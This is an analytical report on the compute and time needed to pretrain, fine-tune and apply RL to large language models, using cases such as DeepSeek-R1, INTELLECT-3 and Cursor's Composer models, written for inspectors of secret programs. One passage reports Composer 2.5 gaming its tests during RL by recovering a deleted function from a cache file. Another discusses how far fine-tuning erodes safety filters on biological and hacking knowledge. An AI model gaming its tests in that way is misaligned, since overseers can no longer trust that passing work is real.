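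Turning the base model into an assistant added little compute in this case. Arcee AI trained on another 117 billion tokens to extend the model to longer texts, and Atkins put the full set of fine-tuning examples at 230 billion tokens. Together these took about 2% as much compute as pretraining. A short stage of RL followed on the same chips. Sirovatka and colleagues describe the preview as preliminary because they had given most of their cluster time to pretraining, and Atkins wanted another month of RL. Developers who do more RL use more compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total.

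An outsider who knows only what a company spent on its final run has to estimate the rest of its research compute spending from other companies. Denain and Wu, for example, estimate that final runs made up roughly a tenth to a quarter of that spending at three companies. Even the two smaller ones spent large amounts on research compute in a year, $141 million at MiniMax and $216 million at Z.ai, not counting hardware that Z.ai owned. MiniMax's final-run share, the highest of the three, may be misleading because about 40% of its final-run compute went to one video model. Without the company's video models, the share falls to about 12%. Denain and Wu call that a lower bound because they could not remove the research behind those models from the total.

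With these shares, a final run of $5 million to $10 million would imply a project of roughly $20 million to $100 million. Arcee AI's total is at the bottom of that range, even though it includes salaries, data and compute. The company probably saved money by using other developers' published work. It took its design for the experts from DeepSeek, and it chose Muon, a new training method, largely because Moonshot had used it for a Kimi model. It also skipped most of the controlled tests that a larger laboratory would have run. Trinity Large is therefore better evidence than MiniMax's or Z.ai's spending that a follower can save money by copying, at least when it wants only one model.

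Successful runs are also more likely than failed ones to become public, because a company that spends the same amount and fails has no model to announce. Arcee AI wrote that it had never pretrained anything remotely similar and had no guarantee that its run would work. For a single model that uses published methods, a low estimate of the total cost is two to four times the cost of the final run. For a program that keeps producing new models, four to ten times is more realistic.

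### How quickly the figures go out of date

Developers need less compute each year to reach the same level of ability, so matching an old model today would take less compute than its original training run used. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

The low estimates are based mostly on pretraining. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three similar ones: nearly threefold a year from Epoch AI (a halving of the compute required every eight months), about fourfold from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and threefold from a study of open models that removes the effect of cheaper hardware.

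The high estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. Its author grouped models by their score on a combined index of ten benchmarks, then measured the yearly drop in the least compute any model had used to reach each score. The weighted average drop was 57-fold and the median was 16-fold.

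The results for individual scores ranged from about twofold to almost 30,000-fold a year, which one commenter took as a sign the method was unreliable. The author replied that the exact number was uncertain but nearly all the results were above threefold, and estimated 20-fold overall, with a likely range of 2 to 200. The commenter agreed that threefold was too low for this purpose. They still disagreed, mainly about whether benchmark scores overstate the gain, since newer developers train more directly for the tests.

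At Llama 3.1 405B's score, for example, the method gives a 210-fold fall in a year, but that result depends heavily on EXAONE 4.0, a model with only 1.2 billion parameters. The small model may well match the large one on this index, but it is unlikely to know as much or be able to do as many kinds of work. An estimate that depends on such pairs is too optimistic for a program that needs broad ability.

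Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. The author calls the evidence shoddy and reports a criticism that one of the author's earlier estimates could be as much as nine times too high. The post also attributes much of the gain to better data, including text written by stronger models, rather than to better algorithms. A secret program would get that part of the saving only if it had good data and a strong model to generate more, though today's open-weight models could generate much of it. Other gains grow with the size of the run, so a program with few chips would benefit less from them. In one experiment, the Transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 6 times less compute than an older design in small runs and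 26 times less in runs thirty times larger.

Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with Trinity Large provides a check that does not depend on fitted curves. The two models have similar scores on several tests of knowledge. DeepSeek reported 75.9% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, and 59.1% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Sirovatka and colleagues report 75.3% and 63.3% for the Trinity Large preview. Arcee AI used about 2.5 times less compute than DeepSeek, thirteen months later, so the compute used fell a little over twofold a year. A larger reduction was probably possible, because Arcee AI was short of time and new to pretraining at this scale. A secret program might also be a capable newcomer in much the same position.

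The table shows what each rate would imply for reaching the same level of ability in December 2026.

| Run | As disclosed | At 3× a year | At 10× a year | At 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²³ | 2 × 10²¹ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10²³ | 3.8 × 10²² | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Trinity Large | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²³ | 4 × 10²² |

The Llama figures, scaled down threefold a year, are still seven times those for DeepSeek-V3, which came out five months later and was at least as strong. Meta had used far more compute than the result required. An analyst who scales down an old figure should start from the run that reached the level in question with the least compute, not the best-known run.

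A reasonable estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of broad ability falls threefold to tenfold a year. At that rate, matching Trinity Large would take roughly 2 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP today, or five to thirteen days on Arcee AI's cluster at the speed of the original run. The dollar cost may have fallen by less, if chip-hour prices have risen in line with Amazon's list price. The saving applies only to a program that accepts the ability of a January 2026 model. A program aiming for the level of Kimi K3.1 Pro has to pay for a newer and much larger model, for which there may be no cheaper training method yet.

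## Compute and time to train further on an existing model

A program that downloads a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro needs compute only for the training it adds, and that amount varies widely. Arcee AI used about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP to turn the Trinity Large base into a simple chat model, while Cursor, a US company that sells an AI coding tool, added roughly 10²⁵ FLOP of training to an open Chinese model, several thousand times as much. An analyst who knows only that a program started from open weights can't tell whether to look for a few dozen chips or ten thousand.

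### Fine-tuning on examples

Instruction tuning, which teaches a base model to answer requests, is the cheapest way to make it useful. Arcee AI tuned the preview version of Trinity Large on 20 billion tokens, for which the size-based formula gives:

6 × 13 × 10⁹ × 20 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP

This is about 0.1% of the compute for pretraining. At the speed of the pretraining run, Arcee AI's 2,048 chips would have finished in just under an hour. The 64 H100s that the company used for its customers' models until 2025 would need about 20 hours at 35% utilisation, or two and a half days at the 11% utilisation of Trinity Large's pretraining.

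The preview was a light version. One pass over the full set of 230 billion tokens that Atkins described takes about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP. Developers rarely get the settings right on the first attempt, and ten trials on the full set would take 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, as much as Arcee AI used to pretrain Trinity Mini.

Memory sets a lower limit on the number of chips, however short the run. At two bytes per parameter, Trinity Large's 398 billion weights fill about 800 gigabytes, the memory of ten H100s. Ordinary training also stores a correction and running averages for every weight, which take up several times as much space as the weights themselves. Tuning a very large model in full therefore requires dozens or hundreds of chips, but only for hours or days. Some developers avoid most of this extra storage by training an adapter, a small set of added weights, and leaving the original weights unchanged.

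A program can also fine-tune on worked solutions from a stronger model, which is a form of distillation. The best-known example is *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 difficult questions with step-by-step solutions from one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. At 35% utilisation, that is about 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about 1/180 of what Arcee AI used to tune its preview.

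Later projects used far more examples. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes how Prime Intellect, the US company that managed the clusters for the Trinity models, fine-tuned the base version of GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from Z.ai. The training data came mainly from two public datasets containing reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated R1. Each training step processed about 33 million tokens. GLM-4.5-Air has about 12 billion active parameters, so one step took about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and four steps took more compute than the whole s1 run.

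Prime Intellect did not have to run DeepSeek's model to get the solutions, because other people had already generated and published them. A program that uses such a dataset benefits from the teacher's computation without running any of it on its own chips or sending the teacher's owner requests that could reveal the distillation.

### Reinforcement learning on smaller models

RL on small models is cheap enough for a university group. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) lists runs on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each taking 60 to 72 hours on four H200s. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory. The longest runs used 288 chip-hours, or about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP at 20% utilisation. Each would cost about $700 at $2.49 per chip-hour, the H100 rental price in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026).

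Some runs are smaller still. Training Open-RS3, a small reasoning model, on 8,000 problems took 96 hours on an A40, an older and slower chip, according to its developers.

These figures cover single runs and leave out much of the work around them. The researchers who trained the four models also ran ablations, repeat runs with one element changed to measure its effect, and each took about as much compute as the original run. To build their training data, they sent about 10,000 requests to an image generator and another 10,000 to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which checked the images. Other companies' chips processed those requests.

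Outsiders often have to estimate how much compute small RL projects used. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* compared several projects that had not published their chip-hours, so it estimated them from the projects' training scripts and settings. An analyst studying a secret program would not even have the scripts.

*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes Ai2's training of a 32-billion-parameter model, is a better guide to the time a state program would need. Ai2 pretrained the base itself, but a program would run the same later stages on someone else's weights. Fine-tuning and RL for the first version took about nine days. About five of those days went to the final RL runs, including at least one lost to instability.

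Much of the rest was a search for good settings. Ai2 ran each stage several times because theory does not yet predict which settings suit a given base model. A program that changes its base model, for example to a newer, better open one, should expect to repeat at least part of that search.

After the release, Ai2 continued its best RL run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to make Olmo 3.1 Think. This added about 113,000 chip-hours, or about 8 × 10²² FLOP if the chips were H100s running at 20% utilisation. At $2 per chip-hour, the extra training would cost about $226,000, which is about 8% of the $2.75 million at which Ai2 values the training of the first version.

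### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025) reports the chip-hours DeepSeek used for RL on a much larger model. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying RL directly to the base version of DeepSeek-V3, without example solutions. It then produced a set of fine-tuning examples and used them with more RL to make DeepSeek-R1.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
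|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Producing fine-tuning examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek ran both training stages on 512 chips, for about 198 hours and 80 hours, or less than 12 days in total. The two stages used about 5% of the chip-hours that V3 needed. Their $294,000 cost is in addition to the $5.6 million for V3.

Epoch AI's estimate is much higher. Its total of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 includes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ for V3, which leaves roughly 7 × 10²³ for everything afterwards. The 147,000 H800-hours that DeepSeek reported could not have supplied that much compute in 16-bit arithmetic, since they come to 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP at full speed and about 10²³ at 20% utilisation. With 8-bit arithmetic throughout, the chips would have had to run at two-thirds of their peak to reach Epoch AI's figure, more than three times the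 utilisation that Denain and Wu assume for RL.

DeepSeek has a commercial interest in appearing efficient, but its figures for the final runs are consistent. Using 512 chips for 278 hours, plus the 5,000 chip-hours for creating examples, gives the reported total. That total excludes earlier experiments, including tests on a smaller model with A100 chips, but these don't explain the gap with Epoch AI's estimate, which was also for the final training. About 10²³ FLOP is therefore the better estimate for the final runs.

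On that estimate, R1's later training took about 3% of its total compute, not the 20% that Erben and colleagues cite. That is still about three times the 1% that Heim and Koessler considered usual. Developers have since spent much larger shares of compute on RL, so R1's share is now a low estimate for a program trying to build a strong agent.

### INTELLECT-3: a small company and another developer's model

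Prime Intellect is a closer match to a secret program than DeepSeek, because it had not pretrained the model it improved. It did the fine-tuning and RL for INTELLECT-3, along with several ablations, on 512 H200s over two months. If the cluster ran the whole time, it used about 740,000 chip-hours, five times DeepSeek's total for R1. At 20% utilisation, this is about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The true figure is probably lower, since chips stand idle between experiments. At the prices Denain and Wu assume, the chip time would cost $1.1 million to $2.2 million.

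The comparison with R1 is not quite fair to Prime Intellect, whose two months include experiments that DeepSeek's total leaves out. Including them makes the figure more useful to an analyst who wants to know how long a program would keep its chips busy. Arcee AI pretrained Trinity Mini from scratch in about 45 days on up to 512 chips of the same type. Prime Intellect spent longer on a cluster of that size improving an existing model than Arcee AI spent pretraining a small one.

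Much of the effort in an RL run goes into preparing the tasks. INTELLECT-3 trained on about 21,000 mathematics problems, 29,000 science questions, 12,000 logic puzzles and 9,000 programming challenges, plus tasks in web research and software repair. Prime Intellect estimated the difficulty of the problems in the first four groups by having a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model attempt each one 8 or 16 times, for nearly 900,000 attempts in total. Because the model was so small, this added very little to the total compute.

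In the software tasks, the model works on a copy of a real project with a known fault. It has up to 200 turns to read files, run commands and edit the code, and earns a reward only if the right tests then pass. Every attempt needs its own isolated computing environment, called a sandbox. Prime Intellect ran more than 4,000 sandboxes at once for the programming challenges and prepared more than 20,000 software projects for the repair tasks. At this scale, standard tools for managing sandboxes took up to 2.5 seconds per command, so the engineers had to write their own.

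Sandboxes run on ordinary processors, so a FLOP count doesn't include them. An inspector who found thousands of short-lived sandboxes next to a group of AI chips would have reason to ask about RL. Sandboxes alone are weak evidence of RL, because many cloud and software companies run similar systems.

### Continued pretraining on a trillion-parameter model

Continued pretraining can take as much compute as the original run. Moonshot made Kimi K2.5, the model that Cursor started from, in this way. Kimi's announcement describes it as the older Kimi K2 with continued pretraining on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. Moonshot had pretrained K2 on 15 trillion tokens too, as it states in *Kimi K2.5* (2026). A further stage on long documents and videos added 0.7 trillion. With 32 billion active parameters, the additions took:

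6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 15.7 × 10¹² ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is more than twice the compute used to pretrain Trinity Large. Moonshot owned the older model, K2, but anyone with a copy of its base weights could have started from the same point.

Few outside developers have gone nearly as far with another company's model. One that has is Cursor, which launched its coding model Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 without naming the base. Synopticon Research's *Moonshot Built the Engine. Cursor Sold the Car* (2026) reports that within a day, a developer found a reference to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the model identifier that Cursor's service returned. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot then described Cursor's work as continued pretraining and "high-compute RL training", and said that Cursor used the model under an authorised commercial partnership with the hosting company Fireworks.

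According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company compared several base models and chose K2.5 for its knowledge of code, its ability to keep track of a program's state, and its running costs. Cursor then continued pretraining on a mix of data that was mostly code. It used most of the compute for this stage on passages of 32,000 tokens, then trained for a shorter phase on passages of up to 256,000 tokens, and finally fine-tuned the model briefly on chosen coding tasks.

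The next stage was RL, in which the model works in a copy of the environment Cursor's customers use, with tools to search and edit files and run commands. A reward reflects whether the code is correct, concise and well constructed, and a penalty discourages needless length. Cursor adjusts all the model's weights. It never trains on the same task twice, so a long run needs a very large supply of tasks.

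Fireworks generated the attempts on clusters in the US and Europe, while Cursor trained the model on its own machines. After every step, Cursor sent out only the changes to the weights, which came to a few gigabytes for a model of a trillion parameters. The clusters did not need a direct connection because they exchanged these files through ordinary cloud storage.

Under this arrangement, the chips an inspector finds at one site may have done only part of the computing for an RL run, and those at the training site may have done the smaller part. Cursor has not published how much of the compute went into generating attempts.

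An inspector can also misjudge the compute used by assuming the wrong number format. Cursor used 4-bit numbers for most of the forward pass in RL and 8-bit numbers for the backward pass, so an estimate based on the chips' peak 16-bit speed could be about four times too low for the 4-bit operations.

### How much compute Cursor added

Cursor has not published the FLOP, tokens or chip-hours used to train Composer 2 or its successor, Composer 2.5, but it has said what share of the compute came from its own training. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, said about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model and the rest from Cursor's training. For Composer 2.5, Cursor puts the share from additional training and RL at 85%.

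An estimate of the compute added depends on what Cursor counts as the base:

- If the base is only the 15 trillion tokens that Moonshot added to make K2.5, it took 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Cursor then added three times that for Composer 2, or about 9 × 10²⁴.
- If the base also includes K2's pretraining and the long-document stage, it took 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Cursor added about 1.8 × 10²⁵.

The wider definition is more natural because K2.5 is the product of both pretraining runs. But Cursor may have used the narrower one, since the 15-trillion-token figure appears at the top of Moonshot's announcement.

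Synopticon Research estimates 1.0 to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a cost of $26 million to $35 million. It counts only K2.5's own 15 trillion tokens, but uses eight operations per parameter per token instead of the usual six, which raises the base by a third. It also relies on Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger's remark that the company's training was "a 4× scale-up". This could mean that the total is four times the base, which agrees with Robinson, or that Cursor added four times the base. Under the second reading and the wider definition of the base, Cursor would have added 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

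Cursor also may not have measured its shares in FLOP. If it measured them in chip-hours, the compute would be lower, because RL keeps chips less busy than pretraining does. For example, if Moonshot's chips ran at 35% of their peak and Cursor's at 20%, three times as many chip-hours would yield only 1.7 times as many operations, or about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the narrower base. Cursor has not said whether its share includes abandoned runs and experiments.

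A reasonable estimate for Composer 2 is therefore about 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range of 5 × 10²⁴ to 2.4 × 10²⁵. Even the lowest figure is almost four times the compute that Arcee AI used to pretrain Trinity Large, and one and a half times the total compute for DeepSeek-V3.

Cursor did this quickly. Moonshot's technical report on K2.5 is dated 2 February 2026, six and a half weeks before Composer 2 went on sale. Cursor might have had the model a little earlier through its partners, and it could have prepared its tasks and software in advance. To perform 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 45 days at 20% utilisation, it would have needed about 11,000 H100s, or about 23,000 for 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With B300s, which Cursor used for continued pretraining, it would have needed about half as many chips, and low-precision arithmetic would have reduced the number further. On a cluster the size of Arcee AI's, the same work would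 take between four and eight months.

For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor kept the same training recipe but used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before, according to its *Introducing Composer 2.5*. In one kind of task, an AI agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model being trained has to rebuild it so that the program's tests pass again. As the model improved, it found ways to pass the tests without solving the tasks as intended, such as recovering a deleted function's definition from a leftover cache file. Cursor used other AI agents to find such cases, which required compute beyond the training run itself.

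An 85% share means Cursor added 5.7 times the base's compute, or 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the narrower base and 3.3 × 10²⁵ with the wider one. The higher figure approaches the 3.8 × 10²⁵ that Meta used to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B. Cursor started again from the same K2.5 checkpoint, so it seems to have repeated some of the training it had done for Composer 2. If it did, the two models together took between 2.5 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on top of Moonshot's compute.

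### When further training costs more than a new model

The table compares these runs with Trinity Large, which Arcee AI pretrained from scratch. The last column converts each compute estimate into time on 1,000 H100s at 20% utilisation, without accounting for whether a run of that size could use that many chips efficiently.

| Model | Training added | Compute added (FLOP) | Disclosed time and chips | Time on 1,000 H100s |
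|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | Fine-tuning on 1,000 solutions | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 26 minutes, 16 H100s | under a minute |
| Open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters | RL | up to 2 × 10²⁰ | 60–72 hours, 4 H200s | up to 17 minutes |
| Trinity Large Preview | Instruction tuning | 1.6 × 10²¹ | not disclosed | 2 hours |
| Olmo 3.1 Think | Extra RL | 8 × 10²² | 21 days, 224 GPUs | 5 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RL and fine-tuning | 10²³ | under 12 days, 512 H800s | 6 days |
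| INTELLECT-3 | Fine-tuning, RL and ablations | up to 5 × 10²³ | 2 months, 512 H200s | up to a month |
| *Trinity Large* | *Pretraining from scratch* | *1.3 × 10²⁴* | *33 days, 2,048 B300s* | *2.5 months* |
| Kimi K2.5 | Continued pretraining | 3 × 10²⁴ | not disclosed | 6 months |
| Composer 2 | Continued pretraining and RL | 0.5–2.4 × 10²⁵ | not disclosed | 10 months to 4 years |
| Composer 2.5 | Continued pretraining and RL | 1.6–3.3 × 10²⁵ | not disclosed | 2.6 to 5.3 years |

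A program with 1,000 H100s could repeat any of the runs up to INTELLECT-3 within about a month, but would need most of a year for Composer 2 even by the lowest estimate. A program with so few chips has a strong reason to build on existing weights and train them only a little further.

The more compute a developer adds to an existing model, the smaller the share it saves by reusing that model. Producing its preview from scratch would have taken Arcee AI about 800 times as much compute as tuning a finished base did. By Cursor's own figures, starting from K2.5 saved it a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 and 15% of the compute behind Composer 2.5. Cursor actually saved more, because these shares leave out the work that preceded Moonshot's final runs. But Synopticon Research estimates that Cursor still spent more on training than the $20 million Arcee AI spent on four models of its own.

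Cursor kept adding compute because, in its tests, both the average attempt and the best of several attempts improved throughout the RL run. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on Cursor's own coding benchmark, compared with 36.0% for K2.5. Moonshot's scores on four visual reasoning tests also kept rising as it used more compute for RL. Neither company has published the compute used at each point, so an analyst cannot calculate how much an additional 10²⁴ FLOP would improve scores.

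Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, which has the Colossus 2 data centre, using ten times as much total compute. If that means ten times the compute of Composer 2.5, the new model will take about 2 to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Cursor had good commercial reasons for switching to pretraining, including independence from a Chinese supplier, and a state program might have similar political reasons.

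The Composer models also show that a program can have a narrow purpose and still use a lot of compute. Cursor wanted a model for one kind of work, and used far more compute on it than Prime Intellect used for mathematics, science, logic, programming and web research together. A secret program to train a model only for software attacks could likewise stop after a few days of RL or continue for months on thousands of chips.

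## How far the starting model limits the result

Building on existing weights is a poor choice if the starting model caps what further training can achieve, because a program that wanted to pass the cap would have to pretrain its own model, however much RL it could run. The evidence on such a cap comes from experiments on small models and from the few companies that have done extensive further training on other developers' models.

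### More pretraining before the same RL

While preparing Composer 2, Cursor tested how much the starting point matters. It gave a much smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B, three different amounts of continued pretraining on code. It then fine-tuned each version on a small dataset and put all three through identical RL runs.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* compares each version's loss on Cursor's own code before RL with its reward afterward. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. The versions with lower loss earned higher rewards.

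The experiment is good evidence that RL doesn't erase differences between starting points, because only the amount of continued pretraining varied. But it was small, with three versions of one model, and each version had the same number of RL steps, so the weakest might have caught up with a longer run.

A program can make up for a weak base model with continued pretraining, but each equal improvement takes more training than the last. On the full-sized model, Cursor found that loss fell linearly with the logarithm of the training done. If going from 1 trillion to 2 trillion tokens lowers the loss by a certain amount, the next equal improvement takes another 2 trillion tokens, and the one after that takes 4 trillion.

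Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained 100-million-parameter models on generated arithmetic word problems, so they knew exactly what data each model had been trained on. With the same total compute, continued pretraining followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Spending most of the compute on continued pretraining worked best for problems only slightly harder than those in pretraining, while much harder problems needed more RL.

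### The dispute over what RL adds

RL might teach a model to solve problems it could never solve before, or it might only make the model more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. If it only improves reliability, the starting model sets a limit that more RL cannot raise.

Researchers try to tell whether reinforcement learning (RL) gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable by measuring pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries on average has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If RL only improves reliability, the trained model should score higher at k = 1, and the starting model should catch up as k grows.

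In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open models before and after reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with a few attempts at each problem, but the base models caught up and then passed them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts, so RL had narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

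Lucky guesses don't explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in one set. The starting model and the trained model had each answered 25 of them correctly. The starting model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of its 25, and the trained model for 23.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trace part of the problem to the way common RL methods give credit. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training favours the attempts that beat the group's average:

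advantage of an attempt = (its score − the group's average score) ÷ the spread of scores in the group

In standard RL, if every attempt at a problem fails, every score is zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. It therefore learns least from problems just beyond its ability.

Cai and colleagues ran standard RL on five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It lowered pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, by 0.5 percentage points on average. They then found 20 problems near the edge of each model's ability, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to them, and ran RL. After three rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the original models.

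Yue and colleagues also found that distillation could add abilities when RL did not. A program that starts from a mid-sized open model can use a stronger open model as the teacher, but one that starts from the strongest open model would need a closed model to add abilities this way. *CoScale-RL* (2026), which reviews the dispute as of January 2026, concludes that widening a model's range is still hard without a large set of worked examples.

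Zhang and colleagues argue that the two sides of the dispute were studying different problems. They pretrained a small model on problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. RL within that range improved pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. When the model practised on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which it could solve only occasionally, pass@128 rose by as much as 42% on problems of up to 20 operations. RL increased the range of problems the model could solve, but only when the practice problems were hard and still solvable.

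### RL on longer tasks

Yue and colleagues tested models that give a single answer and suggested that RL with many steps of interaction might do better. Later work on agents has mostly supported this.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, used reinforcement learning (RL) to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search tool. On 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the trained model solved 81 within 64 attempts each, against 77 for the original. It gained five questions and lost one, a difference small enough to be chance. The difference was clearer between the RL model and a copy fine-tuned to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 training questions, which solved only 73. Only one of these two models solved each of ten questions, and in nine cases it was the RL model.

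*KARL* (2026) describes a larger gain, starting from GLM-4.5-Air, which Prime Intellect also built on. After three rounds of RL, the model's best of two attempts scored higher than the original model's best of sixteen.

Composer 2 is more than a hundred times the size of Zhai's model. Its average and best-of-several scores both rose during RL, and Cursor concluded that RL was widening the set of solutions the model could reach. But a model that has only become more reliable will also improve on the best of a few attempts. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, models without RL often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to match the RL-trained ones, so a rise in best-of-several scores does not settle the question unless it is measured over that many attempts.

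*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looked for the source of the gains from RL by comparing the next actions a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model chose in the same situations before and after training. The trained model chose better in only 47% of situations in programming tasks and 43% in a simple navigation game. When the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand, the trained model chose better in about two-thirds of cases and went on to complete 38.5% of the programming tasks, against 22.9% for the original.

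Recovering from mistakes matters a great deal in long tasks. Suppose a model makes a mistake at one step in ten of a 50-step task. If it never recovers, it finishes the task about 0.5% of the time. If RL teaches it to recover from nine mistakes in ten, it finishes about 60% of the time and becomes usable for long, unsupervised work, even though it makes mistakes just as often.

For a secret program, the distinction between reliability and new ability therefore matters less on long tasks than on exam questions. Zhu and colleagues found that the advantage shrank, and sometimes reversed, when the model had only a few turns, but a state running an agent on its own chips could usually give it many turns.

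### What a program inherits

The hardest thing to change in a downloaded model is its size. Cursor added small parts to Kimi K2.5, including layers that predict several tokens ahead to make the model run faster, but kept the overall design and the 1.04 trillion parameters. Cursor's report says the finished model is probably smaller than closed models of similar ability.

According to *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor掏出新模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said in June 2026 that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 all have fewer than 2 trillion parameters. Others quickly questioned his source for the figures. If he is right, size does not prevent developers from matching those models by building on open weights, since the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. Truell also said that only Anthropic had reached a scale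 of about 10 trillion, which no open-weight model comes close to.

General knowledge is easier to add, though RL is a poor way to add it. Zhang and colleagues showed this by pretraining small models on problems set in one kind of story, plus a varying share of very simple problems set in another. When the simple problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to teach the models to solve harder problems set in the second kind of story. When they made up 1%, RL succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations.

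That 1% may not hold for a model ten thousand times larger, but the general point that RL combines and strengthens skills the model has already learned is more likely to. Open models were trained on enormous amounts of public code, which helps explain why they respond so well to RL on programming. For a field documented mainly in unpublished records, a model would probably need continued pretraining before RL.

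A base model also knows nothing about events after its developer stopped collecting text. This limit is cheap to remove. Adding 100 billion tokens of recent text to a model with as many active parameters as Kimi K3.1 Pro would take:

6 × 104 × 10⁹ × 100 × 10⁹ ≈ 6 × 10²² FLOP

That is about two days of computing on 1,000 H100s at 35% utilisation, and about 5% of the compute Arcee AI used to pretrain Trinity Large. A program could instead skip the training and give the model a search tool. If a treaty stopped new large models, the existing models' knowledge would become more outdated every year, but their size would limit a program much more.

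### Material the developer removed

Some gaps in a model's knowledge are deliberate. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tested how long such gaps last. They filtered text out of their models' pretraining data, then measured what the models knew with questions about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training meant to restore the knowledge, which appears to be more than earlier studies had tried.

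Filtering was also more durable than safeguards applied to a finished model. Even ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text weakened two such safeguards, but it left the filtered models' scores on biological threats unchanged.

These results show that filtering withstands the amount of fine-tuning that a small group might do. They are much weaker evidence about a state, because 300 million tokens is only 1.5% of what Arcee AI used to turn its base model into a simple chat assistant. An inspector can treat pretraining filters as an obstacle to small actors, but has no evidence yet that they would limit a program with thousands of chips.

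Filtering training data may do little to limit a model's hacking ability. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's report on the release. The previous model had scored 33%. So the filtered model failed about twice as often as it would have without the filter, but it kept five-sixths of the improvement over its predecessor.

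Two differences probably explain why this filter did less than O'Brien's. Moonshot started from Kimi K3, and filtering could not remove what K3 had already learned. Hacking also depends heavily on general programming skill, which a developer cannot remove without spoiling the product, whereas questions about biology depend more on particular facts. An analyst should rely on a model's measured score in the relevant field and give little weight to the developer's announcement that it filtered the data.

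### Cursor's move to a model of its own

Cursor is the clearest example of a team that has used both routes. Its early results suggest that RL alone gave it limited gains. For Composer 1.5, Cursor increased RL more than twentyfold over its first model, and the score on CursorBench, its own benchmark, rose from 38.0% to 44.2%. For Composer 2, it added continued pretraining, and the score reached 61.3%. Choosing Kimi K2.5 as the base may have contributed as much to that improvement as the continued pretraining did.

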